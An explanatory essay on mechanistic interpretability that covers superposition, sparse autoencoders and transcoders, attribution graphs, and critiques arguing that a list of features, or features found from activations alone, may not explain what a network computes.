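# Do features explain what neural networks compute, and what does a theory of computation add?

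## What are features, and what is superposition?

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the steps, but training sets the constants in them, called weights, and nobody writes down what any particular weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network gets from its input to its output. Its most common product is a list of features. A feature is a concept, such as "this text is in Arabic" or "there is a dog's snout here", that corresponds to some pattern in the numbers the network computes along the way.

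Researchers disagree about how much a complete list of a network's features would explain. On one view, features are the units a network computes with, so listing them all with their meanings would in effect explain the network. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues described the ability to enumerate every feature as a promising tool for showing that a model will never, for example, deliberately deceive people. On the other view, the list leaves out how the network computes. Lewis Smith, in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), asked how well "with an Arabic feature" explains how a network recognizes Arabic. The feature might only check for Arabic letters, or it might also depend on grammar, and finding it does not show which. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*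 (2025) that a list drawn from a network's internal numbers alone may miss the features that the network's own computations use. Both sides use the same vocabulary, much of it from the 2022 paper.

### Layers, neurons and directions

A layer takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b called the bias, and passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function. Theorists mostly work with the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

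h = ReLU(Wx + b)

Each entry of h belongs to one neuron. For a given input, the whole list h is the layer's activation, a point in the activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. A neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1), where both inputs are either 0 or 1, outputs 1 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and 0 in the other three cases, so it computes "the first but not the second". Without the ReLU, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one matrix multiplication plus a constant, which cannot compute this function. In a language model, a layer like this followed by a second weight matrix is called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). MLPs alternate with attention layers, which move information from word to word, and both add their results to a running total called the residual stream.

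Interpretation would be easy if every neuron stood for one concept. Some neurons do, such as those that clearly detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. But Elhage and colleagues found that such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

So most researchers look for features in directions instead. They assume that a network marks the presence of a feature by moving the activation along a particular direction, which need not line up with any one neuron. Word vectors supplied the classic example, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". If feature i has the value fᵢ on some input and the direction wᵢ, the activation is the sum

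h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

We read a feature back by taking the inner product of h with a readout vector, which in the simplest case is wᵢ. The features may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input; only the step from feature values to the activation is linear.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and wrote their paper with the last in mind. It defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, so it depends on a network that nobody has. Some of what networks represent also has more structure than a set of separate directions. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the relative positions of feature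 vectors carry information that the sum alone does not capture.

### Three features in two dimensions

A space with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more than m features must therefore let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

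The smallest interesting case has three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2) and w₃ = (−½, −√3/2). The inner product of any two of them is −½, so each raw readout equals the feature's own value minus half the sum of the other two. A ReLU then sets negative readouts to zero.

| True feature values | Raw readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
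| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the readout recovers its value exactly. When two are active, both readouts shrink, and the weaker one can fall to zero. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if no feature were active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that no decoder can distinguish these two cases.

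*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same arrangement with colors, using red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red with values (⅓, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with values (1, ⅔, ⅔), because adding an equal amount to all three features doesn't move the point. If at most two colors may be present at once, the ambiguity disappears, because one value must be zero and adding the same positive amount to all three would make every value nonzero. The errors in the second and third rows of the table therefore come from the ReLU readout, not the representation. A decoder that subtracted the smallest raw readout from all three and multiplied the results by ⅔ would get both rows exactly right.

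This arrangement helps when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Suppose each of the three features is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then active together on about 0.03 percent of inputs, and the ReLU readout errs only on those. A network that gave two features a dimension each and dropped the third would err on 1 percent. If each feature were active half the time, the overlapping arrangement would err on half of all inputs, no better than dropping one.

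The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. Shi and colleagues analyze two on-or-off features stored as opposite directions on a single line. As the features get rarer, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of the variation in each, while the best linear readout never recovers more than half. So a linear probe's failure to find a feature is weak evidence that the feature is absent.

Five feature vectors in a plane form a pentagon, in which neighbors have a positive overlap of about 0.31. A ReLU alone does not remove the resulting positive error, but a negative bias does, by subtracting a constant before the ReLU acts. The bias also shrinks the true signal, which the network can offset by lengthening its feature vectors. In high-dimensional spaces, however, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a layer with thousands of neurons could hold a vast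 number of features with little overlap between any two.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, if it stores two features at right angles in a plane, but turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap.

### What *Toy Models of Superposition* found

In 2022 it was an open question whether training produces superposition. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, answered it by training networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network's input was a vector x of n invented features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network had to compress x into m dimensions, fewer than n, and reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The training loss weighted errors on some features more heavily than errors on others.

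With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when the features were dense. As the researchers made the features sparser, the network began to store more of them, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more elaborate arrangements. In runs with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers measured how much of a dimension each feature received by dividing its squared length by the sum of all features' squared overlaps with its direction, including its own. For the triangle above that is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and features in the trained networks clustered at ⅔, as well as at ½ (opposite pairs), ¾ (tetrahedra) and ⅖ (pentagons). Changes between arrangements tended to be abrupt.

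From this they hypothesized that the networks people use in practice may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser networks, in which every feature has its own neuron. The idea is attractive because it would make a list of features equivalent to a list of the larger network's neurons. The experiments support it only indirectly. They show that training can produce superposition when the features are independent, sparse and known in advance, and the researchers thought the tidy geometry might be specific to their setup. Two years later, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024, reissued in 2026) called features and superposition a useful theory that "still isn't that tested". *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, by Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), is more confident and refers to "ample evidence" that networks represent more concepts than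 they have neurons.

### Storing features and computing with them

In those experiments the network only had to reproduce its input. Elhage and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which it had to compute the absolute value of each feature, with inputs now between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, and a network with three features and six neurons learned exactly that. With 100 features and 40 neurons, this solution covers only 20 features. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, the trained network shared its neurons among features and handled more features than it had neurons, with some error.

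In one trick found in the experiment, the network directs most of the interference to an output where it can suppress it. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − ½b), and the network multiplies the result by ½ for a's output and by 2 for b's output. If b = −1 and a = 0, the neuron's value is ½, so b's output is correctly 1 and a's output is wrong by only ¼. If a = 1 and b = 0, the value is 2, so a's output is correctly 1, but b's output is 4 when it should be 0. A second neuron therefore pushes b's output down whenever a is positive, and the final ReLU sets any negative result to zero. The experiment could not measure how much extra computation the sharing made possible, because changing the sparsity also changes the task, so losses at different sparsity levels are not comparable.

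Storing features in superposition differs from computing in superposition. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call the first representational superposition, in which the network uses overlapping directions to pass information through a narrow layer. Computing in superposition means producing more new features than there are neurons, by sharing neurons among functions that are rarely active together. Suppose a layer receives the features "French" and "legal text" and the network needs "French legal text". One neuron can compute this as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). But computing every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons, so Hänni and colleagues looked for a construction that shares neurons among all the pairs.

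Computing features also takes many more neurons than storing them. Storing m′ features can take only on the order of log m′ neurons. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2026), proved that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 neurons for storage and about 4,500 for computation. We therefore can't estimate how many functions a layer can compute by counting the directions that fit into it.

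### How researchers look for features in real networks

The researchers chose the features in the toy models, but nobody knows the features of a trained language model. The two most common tools for estimating them are sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers collect a layer's activations on a large body of text and fit a small network to reconstruct them. The network turns each activation into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of non-zero entries, which pushes the network to use only a few directions for each activation. For any input, the trained network gives a short list of active directions and their strengths. People label each direction by reading the texts that activate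 it.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such tools for Google's Gemma 3 models, calls the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the features the model is thought to have. Its autoencoders have from about 16,000 to a million latents, with a target of 10 to 150 active at a time. The researchers chose the number of latents, so it is not a count of the model's features.

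A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, again with few active latents. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky et al., 2024) uses transcoders because a typical autoencoder feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to trace how one feature gives rise to another. A transcoder is a wider, sparser approximation of the MLP, and researchers can calculate the direct connections between its latents from its weights. As Shi and colleagues note, these connections match the original network's only as far as the approximation is accurate.

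## Would a complete list of features explain a network?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders only estimate a network's features, and the estimates can be wrong. But even a complete list of a language model's true features, each correctly labeled, might not explain how the model works. The most detailed argument that it would not is Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith wrote it while working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, to make clear what that work assumed.

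### The strong feature hypothesis

Researchers call the idea that networks represent features as directions the linear representation hypothesis. Smith splits it into two versions. In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space. In the strong version, all of them are, or the vast majority. He then separates out a further claim, the monosemanticity assumption, which is that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand without looking at the rest of the network. (Smith calls the directions "atoms" and keeps "feature" for the concept an atom stands for.)

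The strong hypothesis and the monosemanticity assumption are independent. A network might compute entirely with directions, many of which match no human concept. Or its variables might all be easy to understand but stored in a format more complicated than a direction. If both claims hold, a large enough catalogue of features completely describes the network as labeled variables acting on one another. The strong hypothesis implies that the catalogue includes every important variable, and monosemanticity implies that each label gives its variable's whole meaning.

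By 2024 Smith considered the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one probably false. Researchers had found many features stored as directions, but that doesn't show that networks store everything this way. He wasn't sure anyone would defend the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity together, but he thought common practice relied on both. Researchers graded an autoencoder by how many of its directions a person could label from the texts that activated them, which makes sense only if those texts show what the directions mean. The proposal to check every feature for danger also depends on the strong hypothesis.

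The strong hypothesis is hard to test directly. A reader of the essay pointed out that existing techniques could not distinguish a network that violates the hypothesis from one that obeys it using directions no human understands. Smith agreed that a test would be hard to design. He noted that strong versions of the hypothesis seem to predict that sparse autoencoders will converge on one fixed set of directions as they grow, and he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models.

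It isn't clear what a "complete" list of features would be. An autoencoder with enough directions could give every data point its own direction and reconstruct all the data without explaining anything. Smith compares this to Borges's character Funes, who gives every number its own name and can't see why that is the opposite of a number system.

### The evidence from steering and attribution graphs

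The case for features has grown stronger since 2024. If a network uses a feature as a variable, changing the feature's value should change the network's behavior in the way the feature's label suggests. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. They found an internal count of the characters in the current line, and substituting the activation typical of a different count changed whether the model started a new line. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 causally influence what the model writes, according to *Transformer Circuits Thread*, RSS Parrot's automated feed of the company's interpretability research.

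Steering shows that a feature affects the output, but not how the network computed the feature's value or how its effect reaches the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses both questions with attribution graphs, which connect transcoder features into circuits.

Their method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Putting it in place of the model's MLPs gives a "replacement model" made of labeled features instead of neurons. Because its errors pile up from layer to layer, the researchers correct it separately for each prompt they study. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on, and hold them fixed. They also add back, at every layer, the difference between the MLP's true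 output and the transcoder's. The corrected version then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, from the words of the prompt and from the error terms. Feature s contributes to feature t the amount

A = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the total weight of the paths from s to t. The features are the nodes of the graph and the contributions are its edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning step removes about nine nodes in ten, at a cost of roughly 20 percent of the behavior explained.

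For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has several parallel paths. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "6 + 9" feature, which supports answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the rough size of the sum, and all the paths together give 95. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6. The model confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit but using the last digit of 9 + 9. The same intervention on the final 9 gave 91, although using the last digit of 6 + 6 would give 92, so the researchers cautioned against relying too much on the exact numbers.

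The "6 + 9" feature is an intermediate step that the network cannot skip. Suppose one feature, computed directly from two numbers, could detect "the sum is 5". It would add a term for the first number, a term for the second and a constant, and fire if the total passed a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would together equal the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems use the same numbers in the same positions. So if the feature fired on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also wrongly fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Someone who had only the label "the sum is 5" would learn that the network represents the sum, but not that it needs two steps to compute it.

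The graphs cover only part of what a model does. On an 18-layer research model, the best uncorrected replacement model, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original in 50 percent of cases. This was a hard test, because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. The transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent on that model and 21.7 percent on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues represent these errors in their graphs as "error nodes", which have no inputs. In one example graph, 61 percent of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest came from error nodes. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said this figure was hard to determine precisely.

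A match in output also doesn't guarantee a match in mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed individual features in the original model and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on other features and the influence scores from the graphs. When they made the same changes in the corrected replacement and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew with every further layer. When the model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The reduced version is easier to read, but it is wrong if the model really does amplify the signal step by step.

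Holding attention fixed leaves another gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model will predict "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier word "Sally" but omits the interesting step, in which an attention head attends to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt". According to RSS Parrot, Anthropic published a method in July 2025 for explaining attention patterns through feature interactions and adding these explanations to the graphs.

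Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode jointly replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. So there is good evidence that many features are working parts of real computations. This evidence doesn't establish the strong hypothesis, because anything the network computes by other means could be in the error nodes.

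### What labels leave out

A graph contains much more than a list of features, and the addition example suggests why the other information matters. Smith gives reasons to think that even a complete list with correct labels would not be enough to explain a network.

One objection is that labeling a feature can postpone the explanation. For example, labeling a feature "Arabic" doesn't explain how the network recognizes Arabic. This objection applies to a list of features but not to a graph, because a graph traces the feature's inputs.

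Smith's next example is a variable that no description of the text could capture. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which equals 4 on the fourth pass. The counter has a simple role in the program but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. If a network had such a variable, people reading the texts that activate it would find no pattern and might discard it as uninterpretable. Smith had no confirmed example, but he saw no reason why the residual stream shouldn't hold such variables, unless models are somehow limited to very shallow computations.

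The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a real counter, but only a partial confirmation. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that represent it, each active over a range of positions in the line, such as 35 to 55 characters. Since the count is a property of the text, a person can work out the label from examples, and Smith had already set aside counters of this kind, such as a feature for the nth item in a list. Even so, *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs*, which repeats the line-breaking study on openly available models, reports that automatically generated labels often miss the features' role in counting.

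Ameisen and colleagues ran into a similar problem with arithmetic, where they could check every label against all the sums of two numbers below 100. They had relied on ordinary text examples and mistaken a "6 + 9" feature for one that marks sums ending in 5. The two are easy to confuse because a number ending in 5 tends to follow both, but they belong to different steps of the calculation. If such mistakes happen in addition, where the right answer is known, they are probably more common among features for something like refusal.

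Smith, adapting Wittgenstein, argues that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. He studied how small language models handle relative clauses and found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these features appeared to have a narrower job on the texts that activated them most strongly, but their role in the relative-clause circuit was no narrower. Ameisen and colleagues give a similar example. Their model had to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different spellings and contexts. For this prompt, all that mattered was that the word starts with D, and all three fed the same later features, a shared role that a fixed label for each feature would have missed.

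Smith's most radical objection comes from an essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett argues against the slogan "no computation without representation", which assumes that a system can know something only if some part of it encodes that thing explicitly, as a spreadsheet cell does. He thinks knowledge can also be tacit, meaning that a system can be disposed to behave in the right way although no part of it represents the rule it follows.

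A chess player has to be able to use some knowledge without consulting a representation of it. To choose a legal move, the player might consult a mental picture of the board, but choosing a move on that picture is nearly the same problem again, so at some point the player must choose without consulting another picture. The player could look up an explicit rule for how knights move, or could have a collection of circuits and habits that together produce legal knight moves, with no feature for the rule. On this view, circuits may be the basic objects, and features may be only a by-product that circuits sometimes produce, rather than the parts they are built from.

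A complete list of a network's features can omit how the network combines them. For example, the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) computes "the first but not the second". A complete list of its variables contains x₁, x₂ and the output, but nothing on the list represents "but not", which is implemented by the weights 2 and −1 and the bias −1. With one neuron, anyone can read the rule from these three numbers. This is much harder when thousands of weights jointly produce a behavior and no small group of them amounts to the rule.

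Smith's largest example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions, its reasons may be stored only in the system as a whole. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, so the example shows only that tacit knowledge can exist. How much of what language models know is tacit remains an open empirical question. Smith also grants that whether knowledge is tacit may matter little for prediction, since we can predict a calculator's answers by supposing that it represents the rules of arithmetic, whatever happens inside it.

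### Features plus their connections

Most people who work on features could accept nearly all of this, because few of them proposed stopping at a list. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the Circuits research program of 2020 framed neural networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar long-term goal of interpretable units joined by interpretable connections that hold on every input. They add that attribution graphs fall short of this goal because each graph is valid for only one prompt.

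In principle the reply is right. For a layer of ReLU units, the input features, weights and thresholds together determine every output, including outputs that follow rules like "but not". A complete description would also include the Arabic feature's inputs and the counter's place in the program. The remaining question is whether anyone can understand that description.

Superposition makes that difficult even when the features are right. The direct connection between two features in different layers, called a virtual weight, is the inner product of the direction the earlier one writes in and the direction the later one reads in. When directions overlap, unrelated features get connections too. In the earlier example of three features stored in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, the network has to copy each feature to its own output, so it needs only one connection of 1 from each feature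 to itself. But the overlaps also create six connections of −½ between different features, which serve no purpose.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such by-products interference weights and consider two definitions. Under the first, interference is the difference between the network and the larger, uncompressed network it imitates. Under the second, a connection is interference if removing it doesn't make the network's predictions worse. The definitions agree for the triangle. The uncompressed network would have no connections between different features, and removing any of the −½ weights never makes predictions worse and improves them when two features are active together. In larger networks the definitions can disagree.

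Ignoring the small weights doesn't solve the problem, because real and interference weights can overlap in size, as they did when Olah and colleagues trained a toy network to imitate a more varied circuit. Testing each connection separately is impractical for a large model, since 10 million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs. The researchers suspected that interference weights may be the fundamental bottleneck for any account of a network that holds across all inputs, and said the main reason to study one prompt at a time was to avoid them. A graph for a single prompt contains only the features active on it, so it leaves out spurious weights between features that are never active together.

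In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues took a feature that promotes the names of games and ranked its virtual weights by size. Many of the strongest connections led to unrelated features. Giving more weight to pairs that are often active together produced a much more sensible list. But this weighting discards an important connection when one feature reliably prevents another from activating, because the two are never active together.

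*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) then measured interference in a trained language model. The model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, and represents its vocabulary of 4,096 tokens (words and pieces of words) in 256 dimensions. It can finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to a next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection worsens every prediction it affects, though other parts of the model usually outweigh it. In another case, the largest weights from a feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, led to tokens in Arabic script.

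The "IN" example is important because both ends of the connection are tokens, which researchers don't have to estimate with a transcoder. Badly chosen features therefore can't explain the spurious connection, which would exist even if researchers knew every feature exactly.

To find out how much of the model was interference, Turner and colleagues wrote out all the virtual weights among tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million. They estimated how much each one affected the model's predictions and removed the least effective first. Removing 70 percent of them raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. The remaining weights were still too many to read. In a random sample, 48 percent of the weights improved the model's predictions on average, though many only slightly. Preserving 90 percent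 of the total benefit would still require about 8 million weights, more than twice the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading a network's circuits.

They attribute the remaining difficulty to the units of description. The same computation can require many connections in one set of units and only a few in another, and units such as parts of speech might suit the model better than individual tokens. The transcoder features were also imperfect, and several had more than one meaning, so the result may overstate how densely connected the model would look with the true features. Still, even the features in a complete and correct list could be densely connected.

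The line-breaking study gives an example of better units. Described in features, Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its character count with ten overlapping detectors, and it has further families of features for the line width and the characters remaining, with many connections among them. Gurnee and colleagues found a shorter description. The counts from 1 to 150 lie along a single twisting curve within six dimensions, and the possible line widths lie along another. Certain attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset, producing a strong signal when the line is nearly full. Both descriptions are accurate, but the researchers say the feature version carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks one continuous quantity into many pieces. They still needed the features to get started, since their earlier attempts without an attribution graph had made little progress because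 they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. The geometric description took them much more time, and they expect the approach to be hard to apply to concepts that lack the obvious scale a count has.

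## Why can a study of activations find the wrong features?

Researchers usually identify features by training a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a single layer. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 Apollo Research post, argues that this can find the wrong features even when the training goes well. The autoencoder may describe the activations accurately and concisely, but with latents that the network doesn't use in its computation.

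### Two meanings of "feature"

The Apollo researchers distinguish the features of the activations from the features of the model. The features of the activations are those that describe a layer's activations in the fewest bits. If you sent a million activations to a colleague using a codebook, they would be the entries of the codebook that made the whole message shortest. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find something close to this, since naming a few active latents takes far fewer bits than listing thousands of numbers.

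A model's features are the variables that its own computations use. One way to define them is to imagine a causal graph of the whole network, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another. There are many ways to divide the activations into features. Under this definition, the right one gives the simplest graph, with the fewest edges and separate modules for circuits that do different things.

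The features of a layer's activations can differ from the variables that later layers read out, because the activations do not depend on those later layers. Two networks can be identical up to some layer and have different weights after it. On the same text, they have the same activations at that layer, and therefore the same features. But the later weights may read out different variables. If they do, any method that uses only those activations will be wrong about at least one of the two networks. These methods include sparse autoencoders, reading individual neurons, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most.

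### Structure that comes from the data

Apollo researchers give four examples in which the features found in a network's activations differ from the features the network uses. In the simplest, a network computes a function of two numbers, x and y, and every data point lies on a complicated curve that the network makes no use of. For example, the network might compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) on points that lie on a circle. It handles x and y separately, and nothing in its weights represents the circle. An autoencoder trained on its activations could still learn one latent for each small arc, because a single active latent then describes both numbers. Real text is full of regularities like this, and a network of limited size can exploit only some of them. Fully understanding the activations may therefore be harder than understanding the network.

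A network with random weights is the extreme case, because it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder, based on texts that activate them. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in other examples activate the latent. In the larger models, the descriptions for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. In a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores were near chance.

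Part of the explanation may be that random weights preserve the sparse structure of text. If an activation is the sparse sum f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ, multiplying it by any matrix W gives f₁Ww₁ + … + fₙWwₙ, which is just as sparse. But latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while latents from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. So Heap and colleagues conclude only that a good average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found what trained networks have learned, not that autoencoders miss it.

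The latents also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder, even though the network's weights stay the same. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tested this on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, using a direction in its activations that earlier work had linked to refusing requests. An autoencoder trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable latents, and one trained on chat data did better. This may only mean that web text contains few refusals to learn from. But Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, found a more general problem by deriving conditions that the best possible dictionary for a dataset must satisfy. Real autoencoders met these conditions on their own training data and increasingly failed them on more distant data.

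### Many dictionaries for the same activations

The Apollo researchers also imagine activations that lie along a one-dimensional curve in a ten-dimensional space. An autoencoder with 500 latents can describe the curve well by assigning each latent a tiny segment. But the network might use only 100 directions, which divide most of the curve more coarsely and the parts where small differences matter much more finely. A network that ends lines at 80 characters, for example, might need to distinguish 78 from 80 but not 20 from 22. Some of the latents would resemble the network's directions, but most would not, and we can't tell from the activations alone which segments matter. The researchers found latents that divide a curve in this way at the input to GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, where the curve encodes each token's position in the text.

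An autoencoder can divide a curve into segments, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can also capture the whole curve with a small group of latents that together span the space the curve lies in. If several dictionaries describe the same activations about equally well, which one an autoencoder learns may depend on chance.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the latents an autoencoder learns depend on chance. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one with a latent in the other, and counted a pair as shared if the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity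 of at least 0.7). Only 42 percent of latents were shared, and only 30 percent for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these were interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so each run misses some interpretable latents that other runs find.

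Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test with 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found less randomness. About 52 percent of the latents reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10 percent in almost none. The reconstruction depended mostly on the stable latents. Removing unstable latents barely worsened it, even when the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. The unstable latents mostly responded to rare surface patterns such as fragments of words. Extra training reduced their share to about 8 percent but no further. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, so reproducibility distinguishes trained from random networks where description scores may not.

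Together, the unstable latents from one run covered roughly the same subspace as those from another, so they were not pure noise. To test whether real features could produce this pattern, the researchers built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different runs consistently found the other 80, but each feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. An autoencoder can therefore reliably find a subspace that a network uses without determining which directions within it are the features.

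Tests on artificial data also show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues placed 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents, as many as there were features. Four leading designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 43 percent. The test was hard because 20 active features in 100 dimensions interfere with each other a lot, but explained variance alone could not have shown which design recovered the most features.

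### Color and shape

Agreement between autoencoder training runs can't prove that the latents are the network's own features, because every run minimizes the same loss and could reach the same wrong answer. In the third Apollo example, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers read color and shape separately, so the model's features are blue, red, square and circle. An autoencoder with four latents could learn these features, with two active for every object, or it could learn one latent for each kind of object, with only one active. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training favors the second because it is sparser, whichever variables the later layers read.

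Many autoencoders penalize the sum of the latents' values instead of the number of active latents, but this penalty is also lower for a single "blue square" latent than for separate "blue" and "square" latents. Suppose the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and every latent's direction has length 1. For a blue square, the separate latents each have the value 1, which adds up to 2, while the single latent has the value √2, or about 1.41.

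Sparsity doesn't always favor latents that represent combinations of features. If three features were active at once in each of two families, representing each cross-family pair would take nine active latents, while representing each feature separately would take six. The Apollo researchers made the same point in reply to a reader. They claim only that a network need not use the sparsest description, so training an autoencoder on one layer can't show whether its latents match the network's variables.

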